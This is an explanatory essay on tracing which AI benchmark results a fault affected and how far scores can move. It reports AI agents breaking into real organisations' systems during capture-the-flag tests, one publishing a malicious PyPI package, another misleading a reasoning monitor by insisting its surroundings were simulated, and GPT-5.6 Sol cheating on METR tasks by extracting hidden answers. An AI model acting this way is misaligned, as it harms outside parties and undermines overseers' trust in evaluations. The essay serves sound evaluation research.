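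Many models in use when EVMbench was released could have trained on the audit reports behind it, though none could have trained on the benchmark itself. OpenZeppelin gives the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 as May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 as August 2025, so GPT-5.2 could have trained on a report from July 2025 but Opus 4.6 could not. Two of the designers' precautions don't help with reports that a model has already learned. They switched off web access during the test so that agents couldn't look the reports up, and they added a marker string that lets developers filter the benchmark's files out of future training data.

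Comparing publication dates with a model's training cutoff gives only a rough list of items that may be contaminated. A report published before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, and a model may have learned something about a later item if, for instance, its developer added newer material in a final round of training. OpenZeppelin did not compare the models' scores on older and newer items, so its dates show only that contamination could have altered the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's Codeforces check on GPT-4 did make that comparison, and its result is evidence that contamination altered scores.

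OpenZeppelin then reviewed only audits from after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely. It found a second fault, judging that four weaknesses listed as high severity in the answer key don't exist. One supposedly lets an attacker drain deposits by making a subtraction fall below zero and wrap round to a huge number. But the version of the programming language the contract uses checks every subtraction and cancels the transaction if the result would be negative. Another involves cancelling the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, so the second fails.

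These wrong answers need a separate trace because they affect every agent's results, whatever its training cutoff. They occur in four items, or 3.3% of the benchmark if all items count equally. All four concern contracts from a single project, Tempo, which is a good reason to check the benchmark's other Tempo items first, since they may have the same problem.

### Following the dependencies

Once the suspect period is clear, the tracer needs to find out what used the faulty part. A directed graph is a convenient way to record this. Each part, result and claim is a node, and an arrow points from each node to those that used it. For example, arrows would lead from a harness to each run it carried out, from the runs to a score, from the score to a composite index, and from the index to a claim about which model leads.

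The exposed results are those that can be reached from the faulty part by following the graph's arrows forward. If the graph is complete, the fault can't have affected anything else. This set is an upper limit on the damage, because an arrow means only that one thing used another, not that it made a difference. In the HAL case, the arrows lead to every episode of both scaffolds, but almost all the damage was in the Generalist's episodes.

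The upper limit on affected results is looser if the nodes are too large. If one node stands for a whole benchmark, a single bad item appears to affect every verdict on that benchmark. If each item has its own node, the bad item affects only one verdict per run and the averages that include it. Some published quantities depend on nearly everything regardless of node size. For example, a model's leaderboard rank depends on every other model's score, so a fault in any of those scores could change it.

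Missing dependencies are the more serious problem, since they make the supposed upper limit on affected results too low. People copy test environments, reuse prompts from other projects and paste scores into spreadsheets, often without noting where they came from. Testers who pin versions and tag their results with provenance can trace most dependencies automatically. Otherwise somebody has to reconstruct them from papers, emails and memory, and the resulting list may be incomplete.

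### How SPEC traced over 2,600 results

The tracing was easy in one case from processor benchmarking. SPEC's CPU 2017 suite measures how fast a computer runs a set of real programs. SPEC supplies their source code, and the tester uses a compiler to turn it into machine instructions. A better compiler makes the programs run faster, which is legitimate as long as other software would benefit too.

In February 2024, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one program and its data to speed up that program. The program, xalancbmk, converts documents from one format to another. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the first count of affected results, over 2,000. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number at more than 2,600. SPEC left the results in its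 database and added a note to each.

The flagged results came from server makers such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo, which had all used Intel's compiler. Each result names its compiler and version, so SPEC did not have to ask the makers what they had used. Tom's Hardware, citing the news site Phoronix, gives the affected versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0, so finding the possibly affected results takes little more than a database search. ServeTheHome checked about 100 records and found SPEC's note on results from older compiler versions but not on those from version 2023.2.3.

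The version number was also better evidence than the date of the test. SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023), one of the flagged records, describes an August 2023 test that used a compiler built in December 2022. Anyone searching by date would have had to guess how long testers keep using an old compiler.

SPEC's current rules make such searches possible by requiring testers to disclose everything needed to reproduce a result, down to any background services they switched off. If testers later learn of something else that affects performance, they must update the publication. The rules give a hypothetical example in which a tester discovers that a new version of an operating system slows machines down and asks SPEC to add a note to every earlier result that used that version.

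SPEC's list identifies results exposed to the compiler optimisation, but there is less evidence of its effect on them. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a flagged HPE server with a newer Dell server whose compiler lacked the optimisation. The newer machine was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower only on xalancbmk, as one would expect if the HPE server's compiler had inflated its score on that program. However, the machines differ in more than their compilers, so the size of the gap can't be attributed to the optimisation alone. Running both compilers on one machine would be a much better test.

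TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes a Phoronix estimate that the optimisation could raise the overall speed score by 9% and the score for running many copies at once by about 4%. The overall speed score is the geometric mean of ten ratios, so multiplying one ratio by f multiplies the score by f^(1/10). A 9% rise would mean the compiler made xalancbmk run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10 ≈ 2.4).

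The Lenovo server's overall score is 15.2, and the highest of its ten program ratios is 30.8, for xalancbmk. SPEC publishes the ratio for each program, so anyone can calculate that the geometric mean of the other nine is about 14.0. That isn't a corrected score, because a valid xalancbmk ratio might be above or below that mean. Although the note covers the whole record, the fault SPEC described is in only one program, so readers can still use the other nine ratios to see how fast the server runs those programs.

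### What Anthropic's review found and missed

The second trace was much harder because the tester had to look for what the agents had done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

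Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environments.

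The six runs belong to three incidents. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

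The count of six covers break-ins, not altered results. In July, Anthropic did not report how many runs had reached the internet without breaking into anything, or whether internet access had changed any scores. An agent with internet access can look up the answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that agents in capture-the-flag tests found the hidden text in online blogs. A search for break-ins would miss such a run because it harms nobody outside the test, but its score is worthless as a measure of capability. Checking whether the capability scores from these evaluations still hold requires a different search of the same transcripts.

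The review also missed some runs. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed another break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts to save time, and the agent had missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation it had asked to investigate.

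The mistake was in drawing up the list, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have corrected it. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, but the fourth incident took place in January. Anyone who had taken April as the start of the suspect period would have left out at least two months of evaluations.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

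Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search, but four cases are a small sample. A search with a 47% chance of catching any one incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Catching all four therefore rules out a very poor search with reasonable confidence, but not a mediocre one. Even this assumes that undiscovered incidents resemble the known ones, which is doubtful because Anthropic's earlier searches found the known ones, and incidents that one search finds easily are probably easy for another search to find.

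A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by false statements in them. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's search used a different tool, but Claude did the reading in both. Network records would be a valuable second source, since they show where a connection went regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

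### Narrowing the list with logs

For most faults, the log of the run is the best evidence of their actual effect. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding first what the analysis should establish, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, should flag anything that might qualify, since a person can check the few hits by hand and discard the false alarms. Someone estimating how much a fault moved an average needs labels that err about equally in both directions, or the estimate will be biased.

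The log must also include the rules the agent was given, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether it broke them. Those rules may be split between the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's hidden instructions. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input and decision. They advise writing exact conditions for each label, refining them on sample transcripts, and then comparing the labels with human judgements on transcripts not used in the refining.

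The next step is to count how often agents tried to look up the answer in runs that passed and in runs that failed. If nearly all the attempts ended in failure, the fault can't have raised the scores much. If attempts are common among passes, evaluators can compare success rates with and without them. Suppose agents looked up the answer in 30 of 100 runs and passed 27 of those, but passed only 35 of the other 70. The success rates are 90% and 50%, a ratio of 1.8. Kirgis and colleagues warn against treating such a ratio as the effect of looking up the answer. It understates how much the lookups helped if agents used them mainly on hard tasks, and overstates it if they used them mainly on easy ones.

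The researchers tried their method on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, with 13 models. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then judged from the logs, without access to the recorded verdict, whether each answer deserved to pass. The researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand and classed 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks as faulty: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

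The measure was the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. Averaged over the models, it rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 that remained. Agents therefore averaged about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, since (50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6. The average roughly doubled because the excluded half consisted of tasks that agents almost always failed. The 40.0% is a fair description of performance on the sound tasks, but we can't infer from it what agents would score on the other 25 if someone repaired them.

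The search could also find only faults that lower scores, because it started from tasks that nearly everyone fails. It couldn't find tasks that pass an agent for doing nothing, and Zhu and colleagues showed that this benchmark has many of those. Anyone who suspects inflated scores has to start instead with tasks that weak agents pass surprisingly often.

A more general objection to reading logs with language models is that the models also make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently. That seems right for behaviour such as opening a file of answers, but it's less convincing when the judgement depends on what the agent believed, as the failure of Anthropic's monitors on the Mythos 5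 run suggests.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If one search finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second search found half of the faults that the first one did. If it found half of all faults, there are about 30 in total. The two searches together found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious faults, which is likely when both use similar models to look for them.

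### Narrowing it without logs

If the logs are gone but the pass/fail results for each item remain, statistics can still point to suspicious items. On a sound test, models that do well overall should pass a typical item more often than weaker models. If weak models pass an item and strong ones fail it, the answer key may be wrong. The key is also worth checking when more models fail an item than expected.

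Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports on a search of this kind by Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues. Their method looks for questions that unusually many models fail. A language model then explains what might be wrong with those questions, and people review the ones it flags. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. In one case, the expected answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars". On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the revision.

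The 84% is the method's precision, the share of flagged questions that were really faulty. The article doesn't report the method's recall, the share of faulty questions that it flagged, so it could have found nearly all the flaws or only a small fraction of them. The method is a good way to decide which questions people should check first, but a question it doesn't flag may still be faulty.

Such statistics also compare items with one another, so they are poor at finding a fault that affects all items alike. No item stands out if a harness loses a random tenth of the answers, or if the whole answer key leaks. Comparing setups works better for these faults, as in the HAL case, where the same models ran under two scaffolds.

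Regrading and new runs give more direct evidence, and research on computer break-ins suggests how to limit the amount of regrading and rerunning. Retro, a system that Taesoo Kim and colleagues built and described in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), records which actions read and changed which files and other objects during normal use. After a break-in, it undoes the attacker's changes, then repeats only the legitimate actions that those changes affected. If a repeated action produces the same output as before, Retro does not need to repeat the actions that used that output.

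Someone tracing affected results can stop at an episode that gets the same verdict after regrading, because that episode gives no reason to recalculate the score, the index or the ranking. This works well when code does the regrading, since the code gives the same answer each time. If an agent is run again, a different verdict may be due to chance, so the rule works better for averages over many runs than for a single run.

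### Conclusions with more than one support

A graph shows whether a conclusion used the faulty part, but not whether the conclusion needed it. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) presents a method for determining this. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that records the reasons for another program's conclusions. De Kleer's version stores, for each conclusion, the minimal sets of assumptions that are each enough to support it, with no unnecessary assumptions in any set. When an assumption fails, the system deletes every set that contains it. The conclusion stands as long as at least one set remains.

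Suppose a developer has tested a coding model in three ways. Benchmark A contains bugs in Python programs, benchmark B contains bugs in Java programs, and both ran through the same harness, H. In a separate trial, T, experienced programmers gave the model bugs from their own work and reviewed its repairs by hand.

The developer claims that the model can repair ordinary bugs, and regards any one of the three tests as sufficient evidence. The score on A depends on both the items and the harness, so its support set is {A, H}. The support set is {B, H} for the score on B and {T} for the trial. The claim therefore has three support sets. A larger set such as {A, H, T} need not be stored, because {T} alone is sufficient.

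The developer also claims that the model is better at Python than at Java. This claim depends on both benchmark scores, so the two sets merge into {A, B, H}.

| What fails | Support left for "can repair ordinary bugs" | Support left for "better at Python than at Java" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {A, H}, {B, H}, {T} | {A, B, H} |
| Items of A | {B, H}, {T} | None |
| Harness H | {T} | None |
| Trial T | {A, H}, {B, H} | {A, B, H} |
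| Harness H and trial T | None | None |

In general, if an argument needs several premises together, one takes a support set from each premise and merges them, in every possible combination. If there are several separate arguments for a conclusion, one collects the sets from all of them. Finally, one deletes any set that contains another. In symbols, where L(x) is the collection of support sets for x, and each argument j for a conclusion C needs the premises x₁ to xₖ:

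L(C) = min ⋃ⱼ { E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₖ : Eᵢ ∈ L(xᵢ) }

The arrows from harness H lead to both claims, so a plain graph marks both as exposed. The support sets show that one of them survives. They also show that the two benchmarks were never independent of each other, since one fault in H removes two of the three tests that might have been counted as separate support for the first claim.

The last row leaves both claims undercut, in Pollock's sense, but not rebutted.

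It helps to state the assumptions precisely, for example as "the harness recorded the runs on benchmark B correctly" rather than "the harness works". If the logs show that the harness fault affected only the runs on A, the tracer can split H into two assumptions, one for each benchmark, and keep the support from B. Without such evidence of what the fault affected, this method rules out as much of the benchmark evidence as the graph does.

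Shared parts are easy to overlook when you write down the support sets. If the company that built benchmark A also recruited the programmers for the trial, it belongs in both sets. An outside tester such as Irregular, which works for several laboratories, may belong in the sets for claims about competing models.

The method's main weakness is that it treats a set of assumptions as sufficient for a claim. De Kleer's system handles conclusions that follow strictly from their assumptions, but evaluation results support a claim only to some degree. After the harness fails, the developer's first claim depends entirely on a trial that may have involved a dozen programmers. The claim still has support, but it deserves less confidence than before, and the support sets don't show how much less.

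They also leave room for wishful thinking. After the harness has failed, a developer may conclude that the trial alone was enough to support the claim, even though nobody would have published it on that basis. The obvious remedy is to write down the support sets with the original claim, before anyone knows which part will fail.

In the worst case, the number of sets also becomes unmanageable. Twenty parts can form up to 184,756 sets, none of which contains another. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, since most published claims about a model depend on a handful of tests. It is harder to find out which harnesses, graders and testers those tests share.

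## How far a single score can move

Suppose a model passes 400 of a benchmark's 500 items, and the maintainers announce that 50 items were faulty. They don't yet know which ones, or whether the faults raised or lowered the model's score. The published score of 80% is off by at most 10 points, because the other 450 verdicts are sound. If the model passed all 50 faulty items but should have failed them, its true score is 350 out of 500, or 70%. If it failed all 50 but should have passed them, its true score is 90%.

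This calculation needs no logs or new run, so it makes sense to do it first for every exposed result. The claim that the model passes most of the items holds anywhere between 70% and 90%, so it needs no further investigation, but the claim that it passes at least three quarters of them needs more evidence.

### Bounds from the share of compromised items

Let s be the observed score and λ (the Greek letter lambda) the share of items that are compromised. The true score is what the model would have got in the same test if no item had been compromised. It satisfies

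s − λ ≤ true score ≤ s + λ

and it can't be below 0 or above 1. One faulty item among N equally weighted ones can move the score by at most 1/N, and λN items are compromised, so the total difference is at most λ.

If a benchmark averages category scores instead of item scores, λ has to be calculated with the same weights. With ten equally weighted categories, one item in a category of 20 items can move the score by 1/200, however many items the other categories contain.

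Results for individual items narrow the range. Suppose the maintainers of the 500-item benchmark identify the 50 faulty items, and the model was recorded as passing 45 of them. Correcting those items can turn at most 45 passes into failures and at most five failures into passes, so the true score lies between 71% and 81%. The range is now λ wide instead of 2λ.

The range shrinks a little more if the fault can only raise scores, as leaked answers usually do. The five failures then stand, and only the passes are in doubt. With k flagged passes among N items:

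s − k/N ≤ true score ≤ s

In the example, this gives 71% to 80%.

Evaluators can also set the faulty items aside and ask how the model did on the clean ones. If nobody knows which items are faulty, the number of passes on clean items is somewhere between (s − λ)N and sN, and there are (1 − λ)N clean items. So:

(s − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ score on the clean items ≤ s/(1 − λ)

In the example, the range is 77.8% to 88.9%. Once the maintainers have identified the items, it narrows to a single score of 355 out of 450, or 78.9%.

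The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived both pairs of limits, s ± λ and the pair for clean data, in a 1995 article in *Econometrica* about data that contain errors. They also explained that the narrower pair applies to the whole population if errors occur independently of the true values, because the clean data are then representative of all the data. For a benchmark, this means that the faulty items must be about as hard for the model as the others, which is often doubtful. For example, well-known or older problems are more likely to have solutions on the web, and they may also be easier.

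These bounds are useless if λ is large. A fault in a grader that scores every item has λ = 1, so the true score could be anything from 0 to 100%. But such a fault often affects only some of the grader's verdicts. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of the graders used in benchmarks for models that handle images, describes graders that search a reply for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. If a grader finds no clear letter, a fallback rule decides the verdict. Changing only this rule moved accuracy by up to 22 points on identical replies. Since the rule has no effect on replies with a readable letter, at least 22% of the replies must have lacked one where accuracy moved by 22 points.

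The same change made no difference for three models that always gave a clean letter. λ is therefore a property of a model's result, and it can differ greatly between two models on the same faulty benchmark. Reading the unclear replies can reduce λ. The audit used a language model to read them, and on one benchmark its labels matched a person's with a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who labelled a smaller sample agreed slightly less, at 0.91.

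None of these ranges allows for chance. They describe what the model would have scored on these particular items, but a reader usually wants to know how it would do on similar ones. Adding the usual 95% margin for 500 items at each end widens the range of 71% to 81% to roughly 67% to 84%.

### Anthropic's BrowseComp correction

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that require a model to find information through web searches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first reported a score of 86.81% for a setup in which one agent delegates the research to others. In March 2026, an improved search of the logs flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model got eight of the 11 right, and Anthropic lowered the score to 86.57%.

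The scores imply that the grader had originally passed all 11 runs, although this isn't explicit in the changelog. A score of 86.81% is 1,099 passes, and 86.57% is 1,096. If x of the 11 runs had originally passed, the new total would be 1,099 − x + 8, which equals 1,096 only if x = 11.

Anthropic could have handled the 11 runs in other ways:

| Treatment of the 11 runs | Passes | Questions | Score |
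|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as passes | 1,099 | 1,266 | 86.81% |
| Count them as failures | 1,088 | 1,266 | 85.94% |
| Drop the questions | 1,088 | 1,255 | 86.69% |
| Run them again without the leaks | 1,096 | 1,266 | 86.57% |

If leaks can only inflate a score, the lower bound comes from counting the affected passes as failures and the upper bound from keeping them. Here the two bounds are 0.87 points apart. The standard error from having only 1,266 questions is about 1 point, so even counting all the affected passes as failures changes the score by less than the uncertainty it already had.

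Removing the 11 questions isn't neutral, because it gives the same score as assuming the model would have passed them at the same rate as the rest. That rate is 86.7%, or 9.5 passes out of 11. The model passed eight in the new run. A model with an 87% chance on each question would pass eight or fewer about one time in six, so the result is compatible with the assumption, though 11 questions are too few to confirm it.

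A new run is the best of the four treatments because it replaces a guess about the model with an observation. It biases the score slightly downward if some flags are false alarms, because a clean pass flagged by mistake may fail the second time, and clean failures are not rerun.

Anthropic corrected the single-agent BrowseComp score differently. The improved search found three more unintended solutions, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning those questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That is the lowest the score could be after correcting those three runs, whereas 86.57% is an estimate of what the other setup would have scored without the leaks. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so the scores for smaller token budgets in the same chart may still include unintended solutions.

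### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of flagged runs made far more difference in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

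METR (2026) detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
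| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR's modelling fix of March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and the three estimates differ by far more than that.

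The spread arises partly because a time horizon has no upper limit. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A few runs on long tasks can change that length a lot.

Suppose a model passes 80% of its four-hour tasks. On ten 16-hour tasks, it passes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate at 16 hours is 40%, and a logistic curve through the two rates crosses 50% at about 12 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Discarding those runs gives a rate of four out of seven, or 57%, and a horizon of 23 hours. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 70% and a horizon of 141 hours. The scoring of three runs can therefore change the 16-hour success rate by 30 points and the horizon by a factor of 12.

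When a score comes from a fitted curve, more passes can also lower it. A model that passes 80% of four-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of about 28 hours by the same calculation. Raising its pass rate on four-hour tasks to 90% lowers the horizon to about 22 hours, because the curve falls more steeply. So counting all flagged runs as failures and then as successes gives strict limits for a pass rate, but only a rough range for a time horizon.

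The other reason is that cheating runs are not a random sample. METR found that discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The 71-hour estimate then depends on extending the curve from other tasks, which assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well on the missing tasks as the curve predicts.

The right way to score runs in which a model cheats depends on why it cheats. If it looks for shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, most of those runs would otherwise have failed, so discarding them makes the model look too capable. If it takes any shortcut it notices, those runs may have been as likely to succeed as any others, and counting them as failures makes the model look too weak.

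The BrowseComp reruns support the second explanation to some extent, since Opus 4.6 could answer most of the flagged questions without the leaks. Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro gives similar support. But both models also solved most of the other items in those tests. A model is much less likely to legitimately pass tasks near the limit of its ability, and those tasks determine its time horizon. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore probably too low, but these other cases give no good way to estimate by how much.

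METR judged from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This makes 270 hours very hard to believe, but it doesn't make 11.3 hours a good measurement. Rerunning the flagged tasks with the exploits removed would be more informative, as long as the model didn't find new ones.

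### Errors in the detector

The bound s − k/N takes the number of flagged passes, k, at face value. The flags usually come from a keyword search or a language model that reads the logs, and both make mistakes. The detector's precision (how many of its flags are right) and recall (how many of the affected runs it flags) can be used to correct the count. If K is the real number of affected runs, then the detector correctly flags K × recall of them, which must equal k × precision. So:

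K = k × precision / recall

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, measures how often AI agents' conclusions identify a hidden physical effect in their experiments, such as the resistance of a glued joint. The researchers first searched the conclusions for keywords. They later had two language models judge 1,684 conclusions, and counted the effect as identified only if both judges agreed that it was. Measured against the judges, the keyword search had a precision of 64% and a recall of 90%.

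If that search flags 100 conclusions, 64 of them are real cases. Those 64 are 90% of all the real cases, so the true total is about 71. The raw count is about 40% too high because the search counted every mention of an effect as a diagnosis.

The same rates have a considerable effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 items, and a detector flags 100 of those passes as depending on a leak:

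| Precision | Recall | Estimated affected passes | Score if all of them become failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 70.0% |
| 64% | 90% | 71 | 72.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 200 | 60.0% |
| 64% | 50% | 128 | 67.2% |

These corrected scores are estimates and no longer guaranteed limits, because the precision and recall were estimated from a sample. Precision and recall may also differ between models. In *SciResearch-Eval*, the keyword search overstated the count for every model except GPT-6 Astra. In one group of 38 episodes at the highest reasoning setting, the search put the share of correct diagnoses at 89%, while the judges put it at 63%. Applying an average correction to every model would leave some scores too high and others too low.

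False alarms are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. A detector that caught all 11 unintended solutions in the BrowseComp evaluation but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 1,255 runs would flag about 24 runs in total, and more than half of those would be false alarms.

People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts. Anthropic did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. A language model reviewed every transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 had found the answers in online discussions of the exam. People then read the flagged transcripts and marked the answers in confirmed cases as incorrect.

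That procedure doesn't catch cases the detector misses, because nobody reads the transcripts it doesn't flag. Eleven days after the first recorded update to the system card, Anthropic reported that a better detector had found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The change is tiny, but it means the first count was too low, and the second may be too.

The only direct way to estimate misses is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If auditors read 300 of the 1,088 unflagged BrowseComp passes and found no problems, the rate of missed cases would probably be below 3/300, or 1%. But 1% of 1,088 is about 11 runs, as many as the detector found. If all of those passes were undeserved too, the lowest possible score would fall from 85.94% to about 85.1%.

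### Audits of failures alone

The choice of which runs to review can determine in advance whether corrections will raise or lower a score. Reviewers who check only the recorded failures may find some that should have been passes, but they can't find undeserved passes, so any corrections can only raise the score. If they instead look only for cheating among the passes, any corrections can only lower it.

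The audit of 150 failed computer-use runs by Dong and colleagues is one-sided in this way. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' labels, then labelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The researchers found 23 wrong verdicts and could not classify another five runs from the surviving evidence. The share of wrong verdicts is 15.3% if all five were real failures, and 18.7% if none was.

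The problem varied across the five benchmarks. WebArena's checks rejected correct work in five of 23 runs. On AssistantBench, a set of questions about the open web, five of 23 runs failed because of broken tasks, for example when a search engine required proof that the user was human. The sample from WorkArena, which tests office tasks, contained no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but a benchmark with a 10% error rate would also show no errors in 24 runs about 8% of the time.

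The audit's corrections would raise a score of 60% to about 65.5%, if the agent's failures resemble the audit's whole sample. The grader wrongly rejected the agent's work in 10.7% of failures. Correcting those adds 10.7% of the 40% of tasks the agent failed, or about 4.3 points, which brings the score to 64.3%. A further 4.7% of failures came from broken tasks, and dropping those tasks accounts for the rest of the increase.

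Now suppose that a share u of the agent's passes was undeserved. With w as the share of failures that should have been passes, and leaving the broken tasks aside, the corrected score is

s + w(1 − s) − us

The two kinds of error cancel when u = w(1 − s)/s. For the agent at 60%, they cancel if 7.1% of its passes were undeserved. For an agent at 80%, the figure is only 2.7%, because that agent has fewer failures to correct and more passes that might be wrong. An audit that checks only failures therefore becomes a worse guide to the true score as agents improve. Earlier work on the benchmarks suggests that passes may also be wrong. For example, the WebArena judge accepted empty replies.

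A developer can honestly raise its model's score by auditing only the failures. Even if every correction is right, the score may become less accurate. Reading a random sample of both passes and failures avoids this, especially if the readers don't know which runs passed.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning with 12 models, did something similar for answer keys. The audit covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those all 12 had solved. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question came from. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of 136 initial flags, 125 stood.

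None of those 125 was among the 60 solved questions sampled. This is some evidence that few passes on solved questions were undeserved, but with a sample that small, the true share of bad keys among them could still be as high as 5%. Dropping all the flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points.

The study also shows how much λ depends on what counts as a fault. Among the questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 flags stood. The reviewers considered the answer key wrong for only four of the flagged questions and outdated for two. Another 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible, and 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Counting only wrong and outdated keys would give a λ for this group one tenth as large as counting every flag.

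### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

Sometimes investigators can establish only a minimum value for λ. MMLU, a long-established set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, is an example. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They looked for questions on which all 12 models chose the same answer but the answer key had a different one.

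EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the answer key was wrong on 63 of the 69 disputed MMLU questions, while the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts preferred an answer that neither the models nor the key had given.

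So at least 63 of the 5,406 keys are wrong, and λ is at least 1.2%. But agreement among 12 models misses some errors. The preprint includes a comparison with MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review that had corrected 85 keys in this set of questions. The 12 models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those keys, so the method missed 51 known errors, or 60%.

Adding those 51 to the 63 gives 114 known wrong keys, which raises the minimum λ to 2.1%. If the method's recall was also 40% for errors that nobody had found before, there are about 158 wrong keys in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The total is higher if experts and models both tend to notice the obvious errors.

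For the 12 models in the study, we can give a narrower range than s ± λ because we know how they answered some of the questions. On 61 questions, every model was right and the key was wrong, so correcting those keys raises each score by 1.1 points. Correcting the 51 other known errors could raise or lower a model's score, depending on whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one in the key. Resolving the six unresolved questions can only raise scores, because all 12 models currently get no credit for them. In total, correcting the known and suspected errors would raise each model's score by between 0.2 and 2.2 points.

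A model outside the study might lose marks overall if the wrong keys were corrected. An older model that often agreed with those keys would have received credit for wrong answers, and how often this happened could not be worked out from the agreement among 12 newer models.

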